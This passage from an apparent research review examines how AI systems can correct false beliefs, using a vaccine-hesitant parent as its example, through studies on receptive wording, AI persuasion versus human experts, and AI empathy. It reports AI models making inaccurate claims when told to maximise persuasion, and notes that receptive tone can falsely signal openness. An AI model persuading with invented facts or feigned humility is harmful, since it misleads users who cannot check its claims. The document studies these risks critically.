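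The second line keeps its negation, although "A healthy immune system copes well with vaccines" would score higher. That version is true, but the parent could read it as general reassurance and miss that it contradicts her. If a reply contains only one "not", this is the best place for it. The last line is also unchanged because it is a safety warning, and softening it to "might want to avoid" could lead a parent to do something dangerous.

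Minson's phrase "I think we both want to…" is a good way for two parents to find common ground, but from an AI system it implies a personal stake in the girl's health. "You want to keep her well" acknowledges the same motive without that implication.

The rewritten lines contain no hedges, even though hedging comes first in the recipe, because the blunt reply contained no claims that needed them.

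### Granting part of the case

A concession grants the other person a specific point. It is easy to confuse with receptive wording, which is a matter of style, because both can begin with "you're right". "I agree with some of what you are saying" raises a message's receptiveness score even if the writer never says which part. Telling a parent worried about vaccines that "children get more vaccines than they used to" is a concession, even if it is said coldly.

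Research on persuasion has mostly studied concession through two-sided messages, which mention arguments against their own conclusion. Some refute those arguments, and others only mention them. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) pooled many experiments that compared both kinds with one-sided messages. Messages that refuted the opposing arguments were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that only mentioned them were somewhat less persuasive than one-sided messages. An earlier meta-analysis by Mike Allen had found the same ranking.

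So if the system tells the parent that children get more vaccines than they used to, it should also explain why this doesn't overload them. Otherwise, it could strengthen her worry. The risk is probably greater with someone who, unlike this parent, had never thought of the objection, because the message would give them a new reason for doubt.

The warning about weak immune systems is harder to fit into this scheme. It is true, so the system can't refute it. The system can specify exactly which children the warning applies to, which limits how far it counts against vaccination in general. But the reply should include the warning even if it makes the case for the vaccine less persuasive, because the parent needs it to make a safe decision.

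Evidence from real arguments gives less support for concession. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) found that concessions were about equally common in comments that won a delta and comments that did not.

This doesn't rule out a benefit from conceding. Commenters may concede more when they face a stubborn opponent or a strong argument, which would hide a benefit. People who post on the forum have also asked for disagreement, so they may need less softening than someone corrected unexpectedly. And a count of concessions barely distinguishes points that the commenter goes on to answer from points left unanswered, although the meta-analyses suggest that this difference matters.

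### Tone when the correction is public

On social media, a person who posts a false claim often has an audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) showed Americans a post with misinformation about raw milk, followed by other users' corrections. The corrections reduced misperceptions whether they were neutral, affirming or uncivil.

The participants in that experiment were bystanders, so the insult didn't threaten their own self-image. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) came closer to the parent's position in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*. They surveyed 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story, and showed each of them a correction. The corrections were either direct or hedged, and some explained the error in more detail than others. Neither difference had much effect on whether people said they would reply, or on whether their replies accepted or resisted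 the correction.

Both experiments tested short messages from strangers, which leave little time for rapport to develop. A conversation gives tone more opportunity to matter.

### Two bots with the same job

*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested this with chatbots in two experiments with 1,035 American adults. Participants rated their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They then explained their most extreme view in at least three sentences, and a bot based on GPT-4o-mini argued against it. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI and had to send at least six messages before moving on.

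All the political bots were told to present counterarguments. The unreceptive bot was also told to use words that earlier research had identified as unreceptive and to avoid receptive ones. The receptive bot did the reverse and ended every message with active listening, mainly by asking questions. A control group talked about firefighters. In the second experiment, participants rated the receptive bot as a far better listener than the unreceptive one (d = 3.50), so they noticed the difference.

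| Outcome | Receptive, listening bot against control (d) | Receptive, listening bot against unreceptive bot (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme view on the issue | 0.27 | close to 0 |
| Warmer feelings towards opponents | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Better opinion of opponents' character | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Willingness to talk to the AI again | not reported | 1.35 |
| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | not reported | 0.29 |

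The unreceptive bot also made people's views less extreme than the control did, by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 (the neutral midpoint) to 5 (the most extreme position). So the way the bot argued made no detectable difference to how far people moved, but it strongly affected whether they wanted to talk to the bot again. Santoro and colleagues found a similar pattern with human listeners.

Hruschka and Appel's preprint reports the difference between the two bots' effects on issue views as −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.20. The middle of that interval is +0.04, so one of the signs must be wrong. Either way, the estimate is near zero, and an advantage of more than about 0.2 is unlikely for either bot. But an advantage of 0.2 would be large compared with the total effect of 0.27, so the experiments can't rule out a useful gain from receptiveness. The evidence that arguing had any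 effect also depends on combining the two experiments, because the groups' views did not differ significantly in the first one alone.

The receptive bot improved feelings towards opponents by 0.55 more than the unreceptive bot did, partly because the unreceptive bot made those feelings worse. Compared with a conversation about firefighters, the receptive bot improved them by 0.23, so the unreceptive bot must have worsened them by about 0.3. Most commercial chatbots don't deliberately avoid acknowledging people, so replacing an ordinary reply with a receptive one would probably improve feelings by less than 0.55.

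The first experiment also included a bot that used receptive wording without the questions. Compared with the unreceptive bot, it improved people's feelings towards opponents (d = 0.55) and their opinion of opponents' character (d = 0.33), but it did not reliably improve either compared with the firefighter chat. This suggests that receptive wording mostly prevents damage and that the questions may add some goodwill. But Hruschka and Appel found no clear difference between the two receptive bots, and left the one without questions out of the second experiment. With about 127 people per group, the first experiment was too small to establish whether the questions add goodwill.

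People who talked to the receptive, listening bot also wrote more receptively than those who talked to the unreceptive bot (d = 0.61). But when participants in the second experiment replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, the groups were equally receptive. Hruschka and Appel took all their measurements right after the conversation, so the warmer feelings may also have faded quickly.

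### Rephrasing other people's arguments

An AI system can also supply receptive wording for arguments that people make themselves. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* with 1,574 Americans in October 2022. They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not to chat online. In some pairs, one person received help from GPT-3.

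Before that person's message went out, GPT-3 suggested three ways to rephrase it. One restated the partner's point, another validated the partner's right to hold a different view, and the third was simply more polite. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it, or keep the original. Writers accepted 1,798 of the 2,742 suggestions, about two thirds. The rewritten messages contained more acknowledgement, agreement and hedging than the originals but covered the same topics.

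The partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in unassisted chats did. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect and hear out their opponents in general, and this increase was about 6 points when the person they were talking to had received all four suggestions. The people using the assistant didn't rate the conversation better, presumably because the kinder words were addressed to their partners, but they too became more willing to hear opponents out.

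The fuller treatment is harder to assess because only 44% of participants had a conversation of the intended length. Argyle and colleagues compared people in long assisted chats with people in equally long unassisted ones. This comparison is fair only if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed in the chat.

People's views of gun laws changed no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and count it as a success, because they wanted to improve conversations without pushing people towards a policy. Nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect on the other outcomes either.

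The experiment also raises a question of sincerity. A writer who clicks on "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may not have thought about the partner's feelings, but still chose the message and can decline to send it. When an AI system talks to the parent directly, no person decides whether the acknowledgement is sincere.

### Being gentle when nearly certain

The recipe's advice to hedge suits political arguments, where most people are surer than they should be. But when a language model corrects a claim that is well established to be false, hedging can understate the evidence. If it says "I think it's possible that vaccines don't overload the immune system", a parent may reasonably conclude that the question is open.

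Minson's example of a highly receptive reply, which scored in the 96th percentile, ends with "possibly sometimes attention is drawn in the wrong places". The wording is pleasant, but it is hard to tell how strongly the writer believes the claim or what would count against it.

Habitual hedging also makes real doubt harder to recognise. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, half with 99% confidence and half with 70%, and its confidence is accurate. About 15 of the less certain answers will be wrong, and probably no more than one of the others. If every answer begins with "I think it's possible that", the user can't tell which 50 to check.

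The system would gain little from hedging. In the updated algorithm, a hedge adds about a sixth as much as a phrase of acknowledgement or agreement. In Martel and colleagues' experiment, hedged corrections did not get a noticeably better reception than direct ones. Hruschka and Appel's receptive bot hedged, but it also acknowledged people and asked them questions, so its results don't show that the hedges were necessary.

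A better approach is to express doubt only where there is some. In the conversation about her nephew's cold, the parent mentioned something the system can't know, and a reply could say so:

> You saw your nephew ill for two weeks after his vaccines, so of course you want to be careful. I can't tell what made him ill. It may have been an ordinary nursery cold. But there is much clearer evidence that vaccines do not overload a healthy child's immune system.

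This reply acknowledges her experience and hedges about the nephew but is firm about the immunology. She can also tell from the contrast between the second and last sentences how sure the system is of each. A model that has learned to treat firmness as unkind might hedge the last sentence too, or drop it.

Receptive wording can mislead people about how open a system is, as well as how confident. Hruschka and Appel asked participants to rate the AI's humility, including whether it was "willing to learn from others". The receptive bot scored about 2.7 points higher than the unreceptive one on a seven-point scale, and its perceived humility helped explain why people wanted to talk to it again. Yet both bots had instructions to oppose the participant's view, whatever the participant said.

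A system can avoid giving that impression falsely by saying what would change its answer. It can truthfully tell the parent, "If a doctor has told you that her immune system is weak, my advice about this vaccine changes." It shouldn't say "I may be wrong about overload" just to sound modest.

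## Information against rapport: AI compared with debaters and canvassers

Experiments on gentle persuasion have mostly tested one method on one or two subjects. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods across 707 political issues. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 language models argue for assigned positions in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

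### Eight instructions

For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. One said only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a method:

| Instruction | Difference from the plain instruction, all experiments | The same, last experiment | Claims per conversation, last experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
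| Choose freely among the methods | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep-canvass | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Just be persuasive | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

(Differences are in points on the 100-point scale. The last experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. A claim is a statement that a fact-checker could verify.)

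The plain instruction moved people 8.3 points more than the control condition did. Deep canvassing must therefore have moved them by nearly 7 points, so it worked, but less well than giving the models no method.

Hackenburg and colleagues may not have tested a fair version of deep canvassing. They describe instructing the model to draw out the person's views thoroughly and then argue, with storytelling as a separate method. In Santoro and colleagues' experiment with human canvassers, storytelling changed attitudes and good listening made no detectable difference. Listening also takes up turns. Conversations averaged seven, so a model that uses three to ask questions has four left to argue its case, which would explain why it made so few claims.

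Instructions that produced more claims generally produced more persuasion (r = 0.77), and each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more attitude change. But with only eight instructions, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. In one clear exception, models told to show that other people agreed made nearly three times as many claims as models given the plain instruction, but persuaded slightly less. A claim like "Most people your age support this" is easy to check, but gives little reason to think that a policy will work.

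Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, an advantage that Argyle and colleagues had not found. A longer exchange gives the model room to make more claims and answer objections, so the advantage may not be due to rapport.

### Politeness without facts

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of two leading candidates before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The standard version used facts and evidence, while another had to argue without them and keep to generalities. In Canada, the instructions for both versions asked the AI to be respectful and to begin by gently acknowledging the person's views.

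The Canadian AIs moved people about 5 points towards their candidate with facts and just over 2 without them. In Poland, the shift without facts fell from 5.2 points to 1.9 for Rafał Trzaskowski and from 5.2 to 0.4 for Karol Nawrocki, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. These are before-to-after changes, so they may include some regression to the mean, but that should affect the versions with and without facts about equally.

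Along with the facts, though, the second version lost its instructions about "compelling arguments" and answering objections. In the transcripts, it offered fewer counterarguments and did less to make people think. So the experiment shows that acknowledgement, courtesy and analogies achieve much less without a reasoned case. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, an AI that had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument also did worse than the standard one.

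In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that did not tailor its replies to the person. As a side effect, it listened less empathetically, built less rapport and told fewer stories. In an unplanned analysis, they compared how people said they would vote in a runoff between the two candidates. Support for Trzaskowski was 11.4 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the standard pro-Trzaskowski AI than among those who had talked to the pro-Nawrocki one. The equivalent gap for Nawrocki was 13.3 points. Removing facts narrowed these gaps by 5.7 and 7.7 points, and removing the tailoring narrowed them by 0.8 and 3.4. Each reduction has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, and only the 7.7 is statistically significant, so this is only a hint that the facts mattered more than the rapport.

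### Debaters and canvassers against AI

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could out-persuade people who are very good at arguing or at talking to strangers. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, which covered ten British policy questions, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade by giving information.

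| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

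Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically already held about 10,000 conversations each. The best in each group except the ordinary people could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI, after the researchers allowed for chance.

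In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than information-led ones, and the AI beat them by 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to stories on subjects they knew little about, or with people who had already rejected their facts. But if rapport gave humans a large advantage over AI, it should have shown up in these conversations.

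### Slowing the AI down

Coached debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

The researchers had more success when they limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

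People also rated the limited AI lower on scales from 0 to 100. Its ratings fell by about 11.8 points for both strength of argument and how much people had learned, by 6.8 for feeling understood, and by 6.4 for enjoyment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the limit mainly took away information rather than warmth.

That is probably right, but the limit also took away some warmth, since feeling understood fell by more than half as much as learning did. A 50-word reply has little room to both paraphrase what someone said and answer it with facts. People also gave their ratings after the AI had tried to persuade them, and those who have just changed their minds may rate everything about the conversation more highly. The AI's advantage evidently didn't come from seeming human, because people rated the limited version 7.5 points more human-like but were less persuaded by it.

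The claim counts are stronger evidence for the information explanation. The unlimited AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

One comparison fits the information explanation less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, so even with coaching they must have made only four or five. Yet they did as well as an AI that made 12. When the researchers included the limited AI in their analysis, humans were about 1.4 points more persuasive than their claim counts predicted, although the margin of error just includes zero. The debaters may have chosen better arguments, or people may have responded to something else about them, possibly including rapport.

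### More empathetic than the canvassers

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the same firm sought donations to Save the Children, as the firm had done for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. People also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. As with the earlier ratings, though, people who had decided to give more may have thought better of whoever persuaded them. Canvassers also normally work in person. But at least in text, an AI can write enough to both give information and seem warm.

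### Five to ten months later

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the issues they had discussed, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

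The AI's facts kept 14% of their original effect on people's attitudes and the humans' arguments kept 5%, though these shares are imprecise because so little of either effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect that the AI's effect might fade faster, because long, rapid replies leave people little time to evaluate each claim, and attitudes that change without much thought tend to change back.

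After this fall, the AI's effect is much closer to that of deep canvassing. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 1.9 points is about 0.08 standard deviations. Kalla and Broockman found an effect of the same size when human canvassers exchanged stories with voters about immigration, and it lasted at least four months. The subjects and delays differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a large lead minutes after a conversation doesn't show that information persuades better than rapport in the long run. None of these experiments compared the effects of a fact-giving AI and a listening AI over such a long period.

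### True and false claims persuade alike

The facts an AI uses to persuade can be wrong, even though persuading with facts may seem more honest than persuading with charm. In the *Levers* experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the leading models became less accurate when told to supply a lot of information. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, nine or ten of them inaccurate. Only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

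The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. The errors probably occur because a model trying to produce as many supporting facts as possible runs out of facts it knows and starts making claims that merely sound right.

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. Some of the newer models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

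Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A user's feeling that a chatbot taught her something may therefore reflect only how much it told her.

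Telling an AI to avoid facts doesn't solve this. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, the version told to avoid facts still made some claims, and these were about 5 points less accurate on a 100-point scale than the standard version's. Vargiu and Nai (2025) also point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, so they could leave one side's voters worse informed than the other's.

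The parent who is worried about vaccines might find a reply with 25 claims more persuasive than one with five, but she couldn't realistically check them all. A few claims that the system has good evidence for would serve her better. Even accurate claims can mislead her if the system selects them to win the argument, for instance by leaving out the warning about weak immune systems.

### Why prejudice might be different

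In the AI deep-canvassing experiment on undocumented immigrants, stories predicted attitude change and informational exchanges did not. This seems to contradict the larger experiments, but it is only a correlation, because participants helped steer their own conversations. The *Levers* experiments provide better evidence of cause, because resistant people were as likely as anyone else to get the model instructed to give facts.

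Prejudice and opinions about policy may also respond to different things. Someone who has never thought much about a rail subsidy might change her mind when she learns what it costs. Dislike of a group may depend less on facts, and hearing a story about one of its members is closer to meeting them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a similar difference between attitudes and actions. In its experiments, the conditions in which people learned more changed their attitudes more, but did not get more of them to take actions such as signing a petition.

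But the difference between prejudice and policy can't be the whole explanation. The story sequence in the immigration experiment also predicted change in policy views. And when Kalla and Broockman's canvassers used arguments alone, neither prejudice nor policy views changed detectably. The canvassers may have made too few arguments. A canvasser on a doorstep has time for a handful, while the AI in the 2026 experiments made 37 claims in about 15 minutes.

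Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, made a more direct comparison on a pro-immigration policy. Some participants watched a video of a teacher explaining a personal reason for supporting the policy, and others talked to a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers found no detectable difference between the two, either immediately or five weeks later. So a personal account may persuade about as well as an arguing AI on this subject, but the two conditions also differed in speaker (human or machine) and format (video or text). A cleaner test would randomly assign participants to discuss immigration with the same AI using stories, facts, both or neither, and measure prejudice and policy views separately.

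## How people judge empathy they know comes from a machine

In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people found an AI more empathetic than professional canvassers, but nobody had told them it was an AI. Chatbot users usually know, and many believe that a machine has no feelings, so a kind sentence may mean less to them even when it fits their situation well.

### Three things called empathy

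People use "empathy" to mean recognising what another person feels, sharing the feeling, or caring about the person. Someone can do one of these without another. A confidence trickster may be very good at recognising fear without caring about anyone, and a nurse can care about a panicking patient without panicking. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Davis argues that anyone who claims AI provides empathy should specify which kind they mean.

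A text can show recognition of what someone feels. Suppose an AI system writes to the parent who is delaying her daughter's measles vaccine, "You saw your nephew ill for two weeks, and you're afraid the same will happen to your daughter." She can judge whether that sentence describes her feelings accurately, even if philosophers dispute whether the system understands anything.

A text can't prove that its writer cares about the reader or shares the reader's feelings. This is also true of a letter from a human stranger, but its reader knows that people can do both.

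Users seem to roughly agree on how AI empathy differs from human empathy. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described AI empathy as a simulation. Most said it differed from human empathy mainly in resonating and caring, and they didn't dismiss everything else about it.

### The same words under two labels

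How empathetic an AI's reply seems can depend on its wording or on what the reader believes about its source. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the two in *AI can help people feel heard*. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. Regardless of who had written it, the researchers told some participants that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI.

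In one experiment, replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so correctly labelled AI and human replies made participants feel about equally heard, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) notes.

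*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how labeling a reply as human or AI affects people's judgments of its empathy. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI generated the replies and the researchers attributed them to either an AI or a human. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant was supposedly writing to them. Those who believed a person had replied found the reply more empathetic (d = 0.34). The AI label also lowered ratings when the researchers varied the length of the replies, the delay before them and the language model that wrote them.

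The result also held in a small replication. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model and 272 participants, and found a gap of d = 0.47. But both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average, so people who knew a reply came from an AI still found it very empathetic, though less so than if a person had written it.

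Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked outsiders, rather than the people receiving support, to judge how compassionate replies were. Across four experiments, 556 participants read short accounts of other people's good and bad experiences, each with one human reply and one from GPT-4. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis hotline who were trained to comfort callers in distress. Participants rated the AI replies 0.83 points more compassionate on a five-point scale when the replies were unlabeled, and 0.38 points more when labels showed which reply came from the AI.

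In the fourth experiment, where everyone saw the labels, the AI's lead was larger for caring (d = 1.02) than for understanding (d = 0.51). People could rate the AI highly on caring even if they thought an AI can't care, because the questions were about whether a reply expressed concern or offered support, which they could judge from the text.

The comparison was also a little unfair to the volunteers. Only five of them wrote replies, and they had trained for telephone calls, where much depends on tone of voice. And an outsider may admire a well-written paragraph that would not comfort a grieving person.

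*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a study of replies on an online medical forum, again found that the true source and the stated source of a reply independently affected its ratings. Participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies they believed a physician had written. A company that cared only about its ratings would therefore have a reason to disguise its AI as a doctor.

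The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing effects. People rate AI-written text as more empathetic than human text, but they rate the same text as less empathetic when they think it came from AI. Much of the medical research can measure only the first effect because it hides the source from raters. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) pooled studies comparing the two, and all but one hid the source. The remaining study did not report whether it had.

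### Choosing a person and rating the AI higher

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a human or an AI and read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth study, they described six situations from their own lives.

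| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in making people feel heard (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 people) | student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 (196 people) | student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 (195 people) | crisis responders and people selected for writing well | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 (148 people) | members of the public | 58.4% | 0.26 |

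(The first study's figure is for a broader rating of the reply's quality.)

The preference for humans was consistent but mild. In the first and last studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. The preference could be stronger among Rubin and colleagues' participants, who, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Study*, were willing to wait days for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered immediately.

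The choices are better evidence than the ratings. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have picked the AI for the situations in which they expected it to do well. Others may have expected little from it and been pleasantly surprised. The AI's lead was also much smaller in the third study, where the human replies were better. These studies support the claim that an AI can write a more comforting paragraph than a typical stranger can, but they didn't compare it with a friend.

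They also can't show what happens over months of use. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe earlier research in which a 25-minute conversation about feelings helped people as much when they believed their partner was an AI as when they believed it was human. Zhao reports a survey of Character.AI users in which those who interacted more with their AI companions tended to have lower well-being, but unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

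### Why the label lowers ratings

One proposed reason for the penalty is that an AI gives up nothing to offer sympathy. A friend who stays on the phone for an hour gives up an hour, which shows that she thinks the caller is worth it. Wenger and colleagues found some support for this, since people felt more heard by replies that seemed to have taken more effort, especially human ones. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans had. Perhaps they answered as if the AI were a person, or took a detailed reply as a sign of hard work. If people credit the AI with more effort, effort can't easily explain the penalty. Rubin and colleagues also did not find that a longer wait made the penalty go away.

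The machine's lack of shared feeling and real concern better explains why people rate its empathy lower. Rubin and colleagues found that the penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care. In Zhao's replication, people who believed a human had replied gave higher ratings for sharing feelings and for caring, while the gap for understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. Rubin and colleagues' first study did not show this pattern, but a later one did. The evidence doesn't show whether the missing feeling or the missing concern matters more.

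Some of the penalty probably has nothing to do with empathy. In the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. The AI label lowered ratings of the advice's empathy (d = 0.27) and reliability (d = 0.28) by about as much. A lack of feelings wouldn't make an author's advice less reliable, so these participants seem to have distrusted AI more generally. They found the advice equally easy to understand under all three labels, so they weren't simply rating everything lower.

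Involving a person did not remove this distrust. People marked down advice labelled as joint work by a human and an AI about as much as advice labelled as AI alone. Rubin and colleagues found that people thought less of a reply labelled as human when they suspected that AI had helped write it, though Zhao's smaller study did not confirm this.

### Is AI empathy worth having?

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that empathic AI could improve people's lives, though it acknowledges serious pitfalls. People sympathise more readily with those who are close or similar to them, and they get tired. An AI can respond to anyone at any hour, for as long as they want to talk. Defenders say that if the purpose of empathy is to help the person who receives it, whether she feels comforted matters more than whether the comfort is "real".

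Critics think this leaves out what makes empathy valuable between people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's article, Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy. Desmond Ong, who led the 2026 review, says in the same article that empathy between humans builds relationships, which give people someone to turn to when they need help later. He also worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who take every problem to an AI never learn to handle problems themselves.

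Another criticism is that the high ratings give us no reason to think the model has any empathy of its own. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton compares AI empathy to the "wisdom of the crowd". When hundreds of people guess the weight of a cow, their average is closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. Similarly, a language model trained on many attempts to comfort people can produce something like their average, without the clumsiness of any one person. On this view, the ratings reflect human empathy that the model has skilfully combined.

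Thornton also compares AI empathy to a placebo, and argues that even clear benefits might not justify using it. A patient given a sugar pill usually believes it is medicine, so the comparison fits a disguised AI well. It fits an honestly labelled AI less well, since people who knew they were reading an AI's replies still rated them highly. But people who know they are talking to an AI don't always keep that in mind. One participant in the interviews about chatbots and privacy said that you "fake yourself into believing" in the AI's empathy because it is more comforting.

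The two sides mostly agree about the experiments. Michael Inzlicht, who defends AI empathy, and Anat Perry, one of its leading critics, co-wrote the 2026 review. The two sides disagree about what empathy is for. The ratings are encouraging if empathy is meant to get someone through a bad evening, but they measure the wrong thing if it is meant to build a relationship in which people look after each other.

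An AI can correct a false belief with less empathy than either side has in mind. The parent needs it to understand her worry well enough to answer it, but she doesn't need it to be her friend. That understanding is recognition, which seems to suffer least of the three kinds of empathy when people are told it comes from an AI.

### From comfort to correction

In most of these experiments, participants described a painful or happy experience and nobody told them they were wrong, so some of the AI's advantage may disappear when it has to disagree. Yin and colleagues found that the AI was better than humans at offering emotional support without too many practical suggestions, but a correction has to include information, which the person may not have wanted. Kind words followed by "but" can also look like a tactic, especially if the user already thinks the system has no feelings.

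Acknowledgement still affects people when they know an AI wrote it. Hruschka and Appel's participants knew they were arguing with a chatbot, and they were much more willing to talk to it again when it was receptive.

Belief change seems to depend even less on whether people think they are talking to a machine. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) had an AI use facts and evidence to argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. They told some participants they were talking to an AI tool and others that it was a human expert, and they varied whether the AI wrote in a human-like conversational tone. Participants' confidence in the beliefs fell, and neither what they were told nor the tone made a significant difference.

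If half the participants got each description, the comparison has a margin of error of about 0.13 standard deviations. It would almost certainly have detected a penalty as large as the 0.34 that Rubin and colleagues found for empathy, but it could easily have missed one of 0.05.

Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a similar result from an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, which tested short political messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and they were just as persuasive when labelled as AI-generated as when attributed to a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result.

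Labelling a message as AI-written can make it feel less empathetic to a parent without reducing how much it changes her beliefs, because she cares more about who is comforting her than about who is giving her a reason. If she worries that vaccines will overload her daughter's immune system, the fact that her daughter encounters thousands of antigens a day is evidence against that worry whether a paediatrician or an AI tells her.

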